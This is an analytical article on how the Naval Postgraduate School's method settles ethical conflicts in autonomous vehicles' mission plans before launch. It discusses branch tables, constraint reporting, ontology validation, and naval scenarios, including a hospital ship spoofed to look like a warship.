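# Settling ethical conflicts in an autonomous vehicle's mission plan before it sets out

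## Ethical conflicts in a mission, and when they can be settled

An autonomous vehicle carries out a task with little or no human control while it is under way. Most of its decisions concern steering, speed and route, but some have a legal or moral side, and sometimes the vehicle ought to do two things but cannot do both. One school of design, at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, has people settle such conflicts in the mission plan before the vehicle sets out, and the vehicle then follows orders. Other designers give the vehicle a ranking of principles or a set of numbers, let it reason about the conflict as it happens, or have it call a person.

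Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, give a short example from the naval school. An uncrewed submarine is following an enemy submarine, which tries to evade it by entering a marine preserve. The mission requires the pursuer to keep contact, but the law bars vessels from the preserve. They would program the vehicle either to abort the mission and return to base or to "flag" the decision for command, much as the captain of a crewed submarine would.

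If the vehicle aborts, people have already decided that the preserve matters more than the pursuit, and an adversary who learns of the rule can escape any vehicle that follows it by entering the preserve. If the vehicle flags the decision instead, people have settled only who will make it, and the commander may well order the vehicle in. Brutzman and colleagues accept that outcome, provided that someone able to take command responsibility has examined and approved it.

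### Plans, goals and constraints

*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework, Volume I*, a glossary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a mission as the highest-level task given to an unmanned system, and a goal as a result or state to achieve or maintain. Examples of goals are reaching a recovery point and maintaining contact with a submarine. A mission plan, or mission orders, consists of the goals, their sequence and the limits that people give a vehicle before it starts. NIST uses "mission planning" more broadly, to include plans that onboard software generates in real time, but the naval argument concerns what people decide before departure.

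An ethical constraint is a legal, safety or moral condition that must hold while the vehicle pursues a goal. In the naval approach, these constraints limit ordinary tasks, such as searching an area or meeting another vessel, rather than forming a separate class of mission. If the vehicle has to stop pursuing a goal because it is about to break a constraint, the plan prescribes a next step, called the constraint branch. In the marine preserve, that step is to abort or to call command. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems* bases this approach on the precept that well-structured orders can give commanders confidence that a vehicle will do what they tell it to and not what they forbid.

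People can make these decisions at different stages. At design time, engineers build the submarine and decide what its sonar and navigation can detect. At planning time, staff prepare one patrol and mark the preserve as out of bounds. The enemy turns towards the preserve only at run time, once the mission is under way. Critics of rules made in advance often have design time in mind. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, object that approaches which fix ethics at design time treat people's ethical expectations as stable, uniform and foreseeable before deployment. The objection is weaker against decisions made at planning time, when the planner knows the waters, the season and the purpose of the trip.

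### Three kinds of conflict

In the marine preserve example, a goal conflicts with a constraint. Two constraints can also conflict, as when an uncrewed aircraft can avoid a collision only by breaking a rule of the air. And one person's safety can conflict with another's, for example when a car can give a pedestrian at the kerb more room only by moving closer to an oncoming motorcyclist.

A conflict between a goal and a constraint is the easiest kind to settle in a plan, because the vehicle can usually stay within the law by giving up the goal. The submarine, for example, loses its quarry but leaves the preserve undisturbed. The loss may be serious, but people can state it before departure and a commander can decide to accept it.

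Giving up the goal does not help when every available action breaks some constraint. An aircraft on a collision course still has to fly somewhere, even if it abandons its survey. Either someone must have specified which breach is worse, or the vehicle must be able to work it out. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes Ethan, a system that handles this case. A planner labels each candidate flight plan with the collisions and rule violations it would involve, and Ethan chooses among the plans using an ethical policy that people have written for the context.

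Even an agreed list of principles may not help when the safety of two people conflicts. The duty to avoid injuring people applies to both the pedestrian and the motorcyclist, so ranking that duty above the traffic rules doesn't determine how to divide the space between them. A designer has to add another criterion, such as the probability and severity of each injury. People also disagree about how to settle such conflicts. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, recall the best-known case in the philosophical literature, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Small changes in how such cases are described alter people's judgements, and many people would reject whichever rule the designer chose.

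### Four things people can fix beforehand

The simplest thing to settle in advance is the response to a listed situation, such as returning to base if the target enters the preserve. The vehicle only has to recognise the situation and act. Many vehicles also use returning to base as a fallback manoeuvre, a fixed action for when normal operation cannot continue. A reviewer can read such a rule and know what the vehicle will do, but the list gives no guidance on unlisted situations.

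People can instead fix a ranking of principles. Suppose that respect for protected waters ranks above keeping contact. The ranking doesn't specify an action, so the submarine could turn back or wait at the boundary and listen. A ranking also covers more conflicts than a list does. Ten principles can clash in 45 pairs, and a single ranking covers them all. Dennis and Fisher define an ethical policy as a finite set of principles with a total order that compares every pair and allows ties. In a strict ranking, or lexicographic order, no gain on a lower principle can make up for a loss on a higher one, so the submarine would stay out of the protected waters however valuable the contact.

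Dennis and Fisher describe an experiment that shows how much one can establish about a ranking. A robot works near a person and some dangerous objects. If the person seems to be heading for danger, a planner proposes points where the robot could intercept them. A governor program then compares the proposals under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which rank protecting humans first, obeying them second and self-preservation third. The researchers used a model checker, a program that examines every possible execution, to test all the ways in which two or three proposals could compare. It confirmed that the robot chose a task that broke the self-preservation law only when every alternative broke a higher law. The check established that the program followed its ranking but, as Dennis and Fisher stress, not that the ranking matched what the people concerned value.

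Weights allow trade-offs that a strict ranking forbids. If planners set the penalty for entering the preserve at 50 and the penalty for losing the target at 30, the submarine stays out. If they raise the penalty for losing the target to 80, it goes in. Planners can use weights to make some pursuits matter more than others, but each number is a moral judgement, and a badly chosen one can override a prohibition that nobody decided to lift. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, raise this objection to systems that act on numerical rewards, where the reward for a mission goal may outweigh the reward for ethical behaviour. They think the risk is greater when the system learns its rewards from data.

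Finally, planners can choose in advance who will decide. The plan then specifies when the vehicle must consult someone and whom it must consult, but leaves the conflict itself unresolved. In the 2022 version of the naval method, a constraint can force the vehicle to consult a human commander before it uses lethal force. This suits conflicts that planners can foresee but do not want to judge before they know the facts. It requires a working communication link and enough time for a reply, and a submarine pursuing another under water may have neither. The plan must therefore also specify what the vehicle does while it waits, so planners still have to choose a response in advance.

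### The assumption, and what a vehicle must perceive

The central assumption of the naval school is that the mission plan has already resolved any ethical conflicts. Brutzman and colleagues mention this briefly in their 2022 paper, when they compare their method with other researchers' logic programs, which let a machine reason about conflicting actions and their effects. They grant that such programs make it possible to reason about competing ethical priorities, which their own work "assumes are resolved by the mission plan". Their guarantees cover obedience to the plan, so a vehicle can obey perfectly and still produce the wrong result if the plan leaves a conflict open or settles it badly.

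They also assume that the robot can interpret its situation in enough detail to recognise when it is about to breach an ethical constraint. This is demanding in the marine preserve case. The submarine needs a chart with the correct boundary and a good estimate of its own position. It must also project its course, since a warning after it has crossed the boundary comes too late, and know that the vessel ahead is still the one it was following.

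The structure of the control software increases this dependence. In the 2013 design, the middle layer holds the vehicle's model of the world and is the first to detect a breach. The top layer, which chooses the next goal, has no data on the vehicle's position or speed. It receives only a report that the current goal has succeeded, has failed or can no longer continue without violating a constraint. If the middle layer wrongly places the submarine a kilometre outside the preserve, the top layer cannot correct the mistake, and the vehicle will break the law even though it follows its orders exactly.

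A constraint must also be checkable. Brutzman and colleagues require every constraint question to have a determinable yes-or-no answer that a human supervisor, a simulation or onboard sensors can supply. "Outside the hazardous area" meets this test. Proportionality, the principle in the law of war that limits force and incidental harm to what the objective justifies, fits badly, and the 2013 paper describes its concerns as vague and hard to quantify. Brutzman and colleagues reply that the question seldom arises under water, because trawlers and dive operations are easy to locate, charts show most seabed infrastructure, and few other civilians are present. Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* similarly holds that telling friend, foe and neutral apart is much simpler at sea than on land. This is plausible for open water, but the argument depends on that favourable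 setting and offers little support for using the method in a city street.

Poor conditions can weaken a vehicle's perception even when the rule it must follow is clear. Diller, Barnes and colleagues (2026), in *REBAR*, propose a benchmark that scores autonomous systems in simulation. For a drone that must identify vehicles, they rate a trial's "ethical difficulty" by rain, fog, altitude and time of day. In their example, the rating climbs from 10 to 100 as altitude rises from 500 to 6,000 metres, or as rain and fog go from none to level 9. Users can adjust the scale, so it doesn't measure anything about the world by itself, but it makes planners state the conditions under which they trust the vehicle. A trial earns only the rating of its easiest condition, so a drone that succeeds in thick fog at low altitude gets no credit for the fog. To pass, the drone need only detect a vehicle in half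 of the camera frames in which one is in view. A planner who writes "break off if a civilian vehicle appears" is relying on detection of about that quality, unless the tests require better.

Diller and colleagues can also replace the drone's camera-based detections with perfect ones and run the mission again. If the breach disappears, faulty perception caused it, and rewriting the mission plan would not have fixed it.

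### What planners must foresee

With a constraint branch, planners do not have to predict why the submarine might approach the preserve, because the same branch applies whether it is chasing an enemy, drifting in a current or avoiding a trawler. They still have to think of the preserve and check that the prescribed response is acceptable wherever the vehicle may be at the time. For example, a submarine that turns for home may have to cross waters that another constraint closes to it, which would replace the conflict between a goal and a constraint with one between two constraints.

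Responsibility also depends on this foresight. Brutzman and colleagues hold that people can be legally or morally liable only for outcomes they could reasonably foresee. A conflict that no planner could have anticipated therefore undermines the method in two ways: the orders may prescribe the wrong step, and it becomes hard to argue that a particular human is responsible for the result.

Some conflicts arise only after the mission has been planned. Autili and colleagues imagine a drone that monitors the environment. More frequent flights give better data, but they disturb wildlife and intrude on the privacy of people nearby. A planner can allow for the breeding season, but a community event that starts while the drone is in the air creates a new conflict between data and privacy.

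Planners can also foresee every element of a situation and still miss how the elements combine. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home whose software had to respond to a fire at night. The developers assigned a value of −1 to having the lights on, because lights use power, and +10 to people being safe. The software applied the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology, which requires that an action's good consequences outweigh the bad and that no bad consequence be the means to a good one. Turning on the lights and calling an evacuation had a total value of +9, so the plan met the first condition. But people needed the lights on to see their way out, so a consequence with a negative value was the means to a good one. The plan therefore failed the second condition, and the software did not evacuate the house.

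Specialists in machine ethics made this mistake on a problem with two actions and a handful of consequences. The original team could not agree on how to fix it, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the power consumption as a later effect of the lights, outside the chain that leads to safety. They conclude that approval by the people concerned is not enough, even when those people can see every value and rule. Someone also has to run specific cases and check what the system does, for example whether the house evacuates in every fire, by day and by night. Naval-style mission orders suit such checks because a person can go through each possible sequence of goals before the vehicle leaves.

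## Mission orders that fix every branch: the Naval Postgraduate School method

The Naval Postgraduate School's method copies the way a navy gives orders to people. A submarine captain leaves port with written orders and may have little contact with headquarters afterwards, but the commander who issued the orders stays responsible for the mission. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2018), in *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robots Under Human Supervision*, complain that ethical control meeting legal requirements has been hard to achieve for uncrewed vehicles. The group proposes writing orders that a person can read from beginning to end.

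### The case for settling conflicts beforehand

The group's argument starts with predictability. The top level of the vehicle's software follows a fixed table of goals, so the same series of results always leads to the same next goal, and a reviewer can work out that goal before launch.

Predictable orders also allow the navy to name a responsible person. Critics of autonomous weapons object that when a machine makes its own decisions, no commander, operator or manufacturer is criminally liable for the harm. Brutzman and colleagues discussed this objection in 2013. *An Implemented Universal Mission Controller with Run Time Ethics Checking* (Brutzman, McGhee and Davis, 2012) had already proposed a remedy. A senior mission specialist rehearses the orders in simulation and formally approves them, and could then be solely accountable in law for any errors in them. Other specialists turn the approved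 orders into robot code in stages, with one named person accountable for each stage.

A plan short enough to rehearse also lets a commander foresee what the vehicle will do, as the group's foresight standard for liability requires. But the group has also written that whoever deploys a lethal system is liable for what it does later, even if nobody foresaw it. On that stricter view, liability does not depend on whether the person understood the plan or whether it was exhaustively tested. The reasons for exhaustive testing are then to prevent harm and to treat the liable person fairly.

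A vehicle may lose communications during its mission. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, argue that people can supervise a vehicle ethically without constant contact if its orders contain limits such as no-fly zones, time limits and permissions it must obtain first. Communication may also be limited deliberately. The Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems and Robots* links the work to Network Optional Warfare, a set of strategies in which naval forces transmit as little as possible to stay hidden. These forces would have little use for a submarine that had to surface and contact its operators whenever two duties conflicted.

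### Three levels of control

The control software, called the Rational Behavior Model, dates from 1993 and is organised like a submarine's crew, in three levels. The execution level, at the bottom, does the work of junior sailors, moving the rudder and diving planes and setting the propeller speed. The tactical level, in the middle, does the work of the watch officers, combining those movements into behaviours such as following waypoints, avoiding obstacles and searching an area. The strategic level, at the top, does the captain's work. It issues a goal, such as searching Area A, and pauses until the tactical level reports the outcome.

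The strategic level receives only that report of success or failure, so a person can stand in for the rest of the vehicle. During a rehearsal, the software prints a command and the person types in whether it succeeded. The strategic logic is the same whether the answer comes from a person, a simulator or a submarine at sea, so the group can test the orders before putting a vehicle in the water.

The group is less strict about the tactical level, which may use loops, memory and even experimental AI. It reasons that any problem there is reported to the top level as a failure or a constraint violation, and the orders already have a branch for each. This reasoning holds for a search that gets stuck, since a time-out can turn it into a failure, but not for a breach that the tactical level fails to notice.

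### The search-and-sample mission

Most of the group's papers use the same small mission, in which an uncrewed submarine searches two areas, takes an environmental sample, meets a second vehicle and goes home. *Ethical Mission Definition and Execution for Maritime Robotic Vehicles* (Davis, Brutzman and colleagues, 2016) sets out which constraints apply to each goal.

| Goal | After success | After failure | Constraints in force |
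|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search Area A | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 2. Take a sample in Area A | Goal 3 | Goal 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 3. Search Area B | Goal 4 | Goal 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| 4. Meet the second vehicle in Area C | Goal 5 | Goal 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 |
| 5. Return to the recovery position | Mission complete | Mission aborted | 1, 2, 5, 7 |

The first three constraints require the vehicle to know its position accurately enough (1) and to have working safety equipment (2) and mission systems (3). Constraint 4 keeps it 1,000 metres to the side of shipping lanes or at least 20 metres deep. Constraint 5 requires it to be able to detect surface vessels within 5,000 metres, and Constraint 6 requires it to stay at least 1,000 metres from any it detects. These six make up the standard example. Davis and colleagues add a seventh for the journey home, a minimum depth of 20 metres.

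The gap between the two distances gives the vehicle time to act. If a boat comes straight at a stationary vehicle at 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, it takes 400 seconds to close from 5,000 metres to 1,000.

Planners write the orders in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language (AVCL), which uses XML, a text format with labelled parts that both people and programs can read. AVCL has twelve types of mission goal, including searching, patrolling, jamming and attacking. A search order can specify a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres and a required detection probability of 0.8, and leaves the route to the tactical level.

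The group could not test everything the language covered. Of the twelve goal types, Davis and colleagues marked only searching, patrolling and repositioning as fully working in both AVCL and the group's simulator, the AUV Workbench. The simulator did not support the rendezvous in the search-and-sample mission, so that goal failed and the vehicle went home as its orders prescribed. Limits on position, depth and time also worked. The rules for avoiding collisions with other vessels did not work, because they needed a more capable path planner and a model of the sensors. A proportionate use of weapons needed models of weapons and threats.

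### A next step for every result

In 2013 the group still treated a looming constraint violation as a kind of failure, though Brutzman and colleagues raised the possibility of a third outcome, which later versions adopted. Separating constraint violations from failures is useful because the sensible response often differs. It makes sense for the vehicle to try Area B after searching Area A and finding nothing, but not after breaking off the search because its safety equipment has failed.

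The group calls the orders together with the program that runs them a Mission Execution Automaton, and defines it as

M = (Q, Γᵢ, Γᵣ, b, δ, γ, q₀, F).

- Q is a finite set of states, here the five goals plus "complete" and "aborted". The mission starts in state q₀ and ends on reaching any state in F.
- Γᵢ is the set of commands that the strategic level can send down, and b is a blank command that does nothing. The function γ: Q → Γᵢ gives the command for each state.
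- Γᵣ is the set of reports that can come back: success, failure or constraint.
- δ: (Q \ F) × Γᵣ → Q gives the next state for each unfinished state and each report.

To include constraints, the group adds a set C and a function τ that assigns some subset of C to each state.

The function δ contains all the branches. In the group's example, δ(search Area A, constraint) is the rendezvous in Area C. The planner has to supply a value of δ for each pair of unfinished goal and report, which makes 5 × 3 = 15 entries for this mission.

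δ also has no memory. Its inputs are the current goal and the latest report, so a vehicle that reaches Area B with a sample on board then follows the same branches as one that found nothing in Area A. A planner who wants to treat the two cases differently must write the Area B search into the orders twice.

Later the group let planners leave entries blank. Brutzman and McGhee (2019), in *Ethical Control Mission Diagrams*, give default rules for the missing branches. A missing failure branch leads wherever the success branch leads, and a missing constraint branch leads to a mission-wide exception state or, if there is none, to the failure branch. These defaults make the diagrams shorter, but they also let a commander approve a response that no planner considered, which is the danger that writing out every branch was supposed to remove.

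### How many sequences a reviewer has to read

With two outcomes per goal, one can count the possible missions by working back from the end. Goal 5 can end in 2 ways. Goal 4 always leads to Goal 5, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 sequences, and Goal 3 always leads to Goal 4, which gives 2 × 4 = 8. Goal 2 leads to Goal 3 after a success and to Goal 5 after a failure, so it has 8 + 2 = 10. Goal 1 leads to Goal 2 or Goal 3, so the total is 10 + 8 = 18 sequences, few enough for a person to read carefully.

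The first published test, by Brutzman and colleagues in 2012, was smaller still. It had only six cases because that version of the orders did not ask whether Goals 3 and 4 had succeeded. Reading through the cases raised two questions that the diagram had not. One was why the vehicle should go home if it fails to get a sample in Area A, when it could try Area B. The other was why it doesn't go home once it has a sample, if the sample is the purpose of the mission. The orders matched the diagram exactly, so these were questions about what the mission was for, and Brutzman and colleagues said that only a higher authority could answer them.

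They then added a question before each goal about whether the vehicle could carry it out ethically. They reported 19 possible sequences, compared with 256 combinations of answers to eight yes-or-no questions. They said they had examined all 19 and agreed that the constraints were correctly in place.

Their printed results do not support this. The written constraint sends the vehicle to Goal 4, the rendezvous, if it cannot search Area A ethically, and the printed program does the same. But in the printed test log, the vehicle goes on to search Area B, which is Goal 3. In this version, Goal 5 can end in 3 ways, Goal 4 has 4 sequences, Goal 3 has 5 and Goal 2 has 9. The program as printed therefore has 9 + 5 + 4 = 18 sequences, while the branch in the log gives 9 + 5 + 5 = 19, the number the authors reported. The program also aborts the mission if sampling would be unethical, although sampling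 appears in neither of the two written constraints.

The group reprinted the log in 2013 alongside the constraint it contradicts. Nothing depended on this simulation, and the group may simply have printed an old log beside a newer program. But the reviewers had designed the mission themselves, had fewer than twenty sequences to read, and still approved a record that did not match the orders. A short program that compared each step in the log with the written rule would have found the discrepancy at once.

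A third outcome for each goal increases the number of sequences to read. A chain of n goals, each with three outcomes, can have up to 3ⁿ sequences, or 243 for five goals. The real number is usually lower because some branches skip goals. If a constraint violation during sampling sent the vehicle home, and one in Area B sent it on to the rendezvous, the example would have 69 sequences. But the limit rises to 59,049 for ten goals and about 3.5 billion for twenty. The branch table for twenty goals has only 60 entries, so a reviewer could still check each step of a long mission even when there were too many sequences to read.

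### When two constraints cannot both hold

Suppose Area A lies in water 15 metres deep and the vehicle is 1,200 metres from a shipping lane. A fishing boat approaches from the other side, and shoals block every way round it. The vehicle can stay 1,000 metres from the boat only by moving into the 1,000-metre margin beside the lane. Constraint 4 would allow that if the vehicle were 20 metres deep, but the water is too shallow. The vehicle must therefore break either Constraint 4 or Constraint 6.

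Which breach is less bad depends on the traffic. If the lane is empty, entering the margin harms nobody. If tankers are using the lane, letting the fishing boat pass at 800 metres would be safer.

The plan cannot express this. A goal may have several constraints, but Brutzman and colleagues require them to produce a single yes-or-no result. The strategic level receives a report that the vehicle cannot continue within its constraints, but the report does not specify which constraint is at stake or how serious the breach would be. In Brutzman and colleagues' 2017 position paper, the same report may also mean that time for the goal has run out or that the vehicle cannot determine whether it has succeeded.

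In one of the group's published test traces, the search of Area A ends in a constraint violation, so the vehicle is to go to the rendezvous. The rendezvous also ends in a constraint violation, so the vehicle turns for home. The return to base violates a constraint too, and the mission aborts.

The shallow-water case follows this trace exactly. Constraints 4 and 6 apply to the rendezvous, so the same boat blocks it. Neither applies to the journey home, but Constraint 7 requires the vehicle to stay 20 metres deep. The water is only 15 metres deep, so the vehicle runs out of orders without having moved.

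An order to "abort" does not specify what the vehicle should do next. In the 2019 diagrams, a vehicle that can no longer operate halts and deploys a recovery beacon, and one with an unplanned problem halts and awaits orders. If the vehicle in shallow water halts, the boat comes within 1,000 metres, violating Constraint 6. The orders in effect rank the shipping-lane margin above the distance from the boat, although nobody chose that ranking.

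Planners who foresee the clash can add an escape goal that carries Constraint 6 but not Constraint 4, so that the vehicle may enter the margin to avoid a boat. By attaching different constraints to different goals, they can express a rough order of importance. But the strategic level still needs enough information to select the escape goal at the right time, and a report of "constraint" alone does not provide it.

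The formal definition allows more detailed reports, since Γᵣ can be any finite set. If each of the six standard constraints had its own report, the branch table would grow from 15 entries to 40. Reporting every combination of them would require 63 constraint reports besides success and failure, and up to 325 entries. The group chose three reports to keep the orders readable. In its 2020 report, the Naval Postgraduate School concluded from a lifeboat-tracking scenario, one of its four naval scenarios, that several constraints can coexist but need careful thought.

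### Checking that the vehicle can do what the orders require

Orders can be clear and still go to the wrong vehicle. To prevent this, the group built the Mission Execution Ontology. An ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them, from which software can draw conclusions. This one links missions, goals, constraints and vehicles, and it includes two rules about what a vehicle must be able to do before a mission counts as performable:

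- M6: performableBy(M, V) only if, for every constraint C of mission M, canIdentify(V, C).
- M7: performableBy(M, V) only if, for every goal G in mission M, hasCapability(V, G).

M6 requires the vehicle to be able to recognise every constraint, and M7 requires it to be able to carry out every goal. Other rules connect these abilities to equipment. For Constraint 5, the planners would need to record a sensor that can test whether the vehicle can detect surface vessels at 5,000 metres. If a vehicle they are considering lacks one, they have to choose another vehicle or change the orders.

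The check is only as reliable as the planners' records. A sonar that reaches 5,000 metres in calm water may not do so in a storm, and the ontology models neither. Brutzman and colleagues said in 2022 that they leave out what each constraint means, including the signs of an imminent violation. They also leave out the detailed conditions for starting a goal and for counting it as a success or failure. Developers must describe all of these separately, in text and diagrams.

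This limits what the validation can establish. The project aims to confirm that orders contain no internal contradictions, and the ontology can detect a mission with two starting goals or a goal that nothing leads to. But it represents Constraints 4 and 6 as labels linked to goals and sensors. Without the distances and the chart, no reasoner could work out that they clash in shallow water near a shipping lane. Brutzman and colleagues also say the ontology can confirm that no run of the mission breaks a constraint. That can hold only where the vehicle recognises the danger in time and still has a permitted action available.

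The group also had trouble with OWL, the Web Ontology Language in which it wrote the ontology, because OWL deals awkwardly with conditions on "every" member of a set. OWL could easily state that if a vehicle can perform a mission, it can recognise all the mission's constraints. It could not easily state the converse, which planners need to determine from a list of sensors whether a vehicle is suitable. A careless planner could therefore get the reasoning backwards by declaring that the vehicle can perform the mission, from which the software would infer that the vehicle recognises every constraint.

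OWL would not necessarily flag the missing sensor, because it treats an unrecorded fact as unknown rather than false. In 2022 Brutzman and colleagues reported that, as a result, the software sometimes inferred extra objects from rules they had meant as limits, and sometimes concluded that two differently named things were the same. They were looking into SHACL, a language for checking whether data meet stated conditions, as a replacement. The ontology also had no general way to express the ban on a goal following itself, so a separate program had to check for this.

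### Two submarines and the objection to reasoning from rules

The group's distrust of machine reasoning goes back to its first vehicle, Phoenix, which the Naval Postgraduate School describes as about 6 feet (1.8 metres) long and 600 pounds (270 kilograms). In its sea tests in the mid-1990s, Phoenix carried a separate computer for Prolog, a programming language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the machine searches for a proof. To run a mission, the software in effect tried to prove that it could achieve all the goals while observing all the constraints. If it found no proof, it aborted the mission.

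Phoenix completed all its missions in the water and was never lost. But the researchers concluded that they could not, in general, prove this kind of mission control correct. Phoenix's successor in the early 2000s, Aries, was about 8 feet (2.4 metres) long and weighed about 1,000 pounds (450 kilograms). For Aries, the researchers used a finite set of states and verified its missions by checking every possible outcome.

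Neither vehicle had ethical constraints in its mission software, so the sea trials support only the three-level design and the branching between goals. The evidence for the constraint branch comes from simulations and from rehearsals in which people typed the vehicle's replies.

The group explains why rules are dangerous by citing the logician Kurt Gödel, who it says proved in 1931 that integer arithmetic cannot have an axiomatic basis. This overstates the result. Gödel showed that if a set of axioms is consistent, covers enough arithmetic, and can be listed by a program, then some truths of arithmetic do not follow from it. Rules for a five-goal mission do not need that much arithmetic. If the rules consist of a finite number of yes-or-no statements, a computer can determine what follows from them by trying every combination of true and false, and ten statements have only 1,024 combinations.

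The difficulty arises with unrestricted predicate logic, whose statements can range over unlimited collections of objects. No program can decide every question in that logic, but Gödel's theorem is no argument against a small, finite set of rules. The group makes this distinction when it recommends propositional logic, the yes-or-no kind, for the strategic level. By 2022 it had also stopped using Prolog to validate missions because it considered Prolog potentially undecidable.

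One of the group's better arguments is that rules can contradict each other without anyone noticing. Suppose one rule sends the vehicle home when its battery runs low, and another forbids it to cross a firing range between it and its base. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, and a real program's behavior may depend on details such as the order in which it tries the rules.

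The rules also give a reviewer no list of behaviours to approve, because the software works out its actions as the situation develops. Someone who has read every rule may still not know what the vehicle will do. Davis and colleagues say that outcomes become unpredictable if robots reason from general principles. They call this the "HAL effect", after the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

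A mission with fixed branches can still have contradictions, as the boat in shallow water shows, but the contradiction has a known result, the aborted mission, which a commander can examine and reject beforehand. That is a substantial advantage for a navy that needs a particular officer to answer for the mission, though it will matter little to someone who trusts the vehicle's judgement more than the planner's foresight.

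### Letting the mission repeat a goal

The group at first banned loops from the strategic level because, if a vehicle can return to an earlier goal, the list of possible sequences is endless and no one can read it all. But many tasks at sea require loops. A vehicle tracking a lifeboat, for example, has to keep watching and reporting until someone relieves it.

Brutzman and McGhee include loops in their diagrams of that mission, with preset time-outs and a note that the looping is bounded. Similarly, the Naval Postgraduate School lists conditions that should end a repeated task, such as a maximum number of rounds, low power, damage or a hazard to friendly vessels. By 2022, Brutzman and colleagues had relaxed the ban for missions with time-outs.

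A time-out ensures that the mission ends, but it does little to limit the number of possible sequences. For example, in a loop of two goals, watching and reporting, either goal can succeed or fail without breaking the loop. One round can go 4 ways, so ten rounds can go 4¹⁰ ways, which is more than a million and too many for any officer to rehearse.

Reviewers can still check each entry in the branch table. They can also use a model checker, like the one in Dennis and Fisher's robot experiment, which can handle loops because the number of states is finite. It could verify, for example, that no route leads from a warning to an attack without a human decision in between, but only if someone thinks to check for that. The officer who approves such a mission has therefore seen proof that it avoids certain listed faults, while the officer who approved the five-goal mission could read everything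 it might do.

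## Leaving the hardest military decisions to a person

Mission orders can leave some decisions to the vehicle's commander by making the vehicle stop at a certain point and wait. In a 2020 study with the weapons maker Raytheon, which funded it, the Naval Postgraduate School worked out how to do this in four naval missions. The first mission takes place beside the commander's ship. In the last, an enemy tries to trick the vehicle into attacking a hospital ship. The study does not list the competing priorities in each mission, but its descriptions make them fairly clear.

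| Mission | Competing priorities | What the orders settle | What the commander decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sailor overboard | Watching the sailor; keeping clear of the rescuers | Follow the sailor until rescuers or another craft take over | Whether the vehicle should stand off; whether to steer it by hand |
| Lifeboat tracking | Staying with the lifeboat; keeping enough fuel to return | What to do when fuel runs low or the link fails | How to run the rescue |
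| Pirate attack | Protecting a merchant crew; holding back lethal force | The steps from search to warning; staying with the merchant ship | Whether the boats are hostile; whether to use lethal force |
| Hospital ship | Defending the task force quickly; sparing a protected ship | No attack without identification and permission | Whether the identification is right; whether to use lethal force |

When a sailor falls overboard, ships and crewed aircraft head for the same spot as the uncrewed vehicle, which may obstruct them if it stays close. Planners give each craft its own route to reduce that risk. If the vehicle still gets in the way, the commander is near enough to notice and correct it. Asking a person works well here because that person can answer at once.

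The lifeboat is over the horizon, where the link to the ship may be intermittent. The study therefore calls for advance guidance on how the vehicle should behave when it loses contact. It also suggests that another vessel could take over supervision partway through, which would help if the first ship had to sail out of range.

The vehicle's orders are to search for pirates, approach them, track them and warn them, at a pace the commander controls. The study also describes a conflict that it leaves unresolved. If the vehicle runs low on ammunition, the team must decide whether it fights to the finish or stays in reserve. Those options could be ranked before departure, but the right choice depends on how many pirates remain and whether help is coming, which planners cannot know in advance.

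### The hospital ship

In the fourth mission, uncrewed vehicles patrol the edge of a task force. An enemy makes a hospital ship appear to emit a warship's electronic signals. The ship poses no threat, but believing the signals is dangerous. They make the duty to defend the fleet seem to conflict with the duty to spare the ship, which the law of war protects from attack.

The study compares two sets of orders. Under the first, the vehicles sense, decide and act, so they counterattack as soon as they detect the signals. A swarm of robots strikes a friendly or neutral ship, and the enemy has caused this without firing a weapon. The study calls the strike a war crime and expects the navy to respond by withdrawing all its uncrewed systems. International criminal law generally reserves the term "war crime" for intentional attacks, so an honest mistake might not qualify, but the attack would still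 hit people the law protects.

The second set of orders follows the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting described by the US Air Force strategist John Boyd. In the orienting step, a vehicle classifies the contact as friend, foe, neutral or unknown and compares the signals with other information. Before the vehicle can attack, the commander must confirm the classification and permit lethal force. The commander has done neither, so the vehicle instead reports the threat and starts searching for whoever is really hostile.

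The two versions differ in two ways, so it is hard to tell which difference saves the ship. A vehicle that compared the signals with a white hull and red crosses might hold its fire without consulting anyone, while a commander who saw only a report of warship signals might approve the attack. Both versions are also decision diagrams rather than trials with real officers, and according to the study, its method still needs demonstrations for all four missions.

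The Naval Postgraduate School also concludes that human confirmation speeds up the defence of the fleet. That is plausible when the signals are false, because the vehicles start looking for the real attacker sooner. It is doubtful when the signals are genuine, because a missile flying at 300 metres per second from a warship 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds, and the commander would have to spend some of that time checking a classification.

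Planners can ease this conflict by approving the missile's interception in advance and leaving only the counterattack to the commander, since interception harms nobody on the ship that seems to have launched the missile. Automated air defences already work this way. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes them as completing engagements without human intervention, but only in narrow circumstances and within parameters a person has set.

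From the four missions the study derives four levels at which the navy could qualify a vehicle, much as it qualifies sailors:

- Level 1, basic: the vehicle may apply lifesaving force in close coordination with the commander, as with the sailor overboard.
- Level 2, intermediate: it may apply lifesaving force far from the commander, as in search and rescue.
- Level 3, advanced: it may apply lifesaving or lethal force over long periods, with restraint throughout, as against pirates.
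- Level 4, operational standard: it may do so where an enemy interferes and deceives. A person must confirm the classification and authorise lethal force, and the response must be proportionate.

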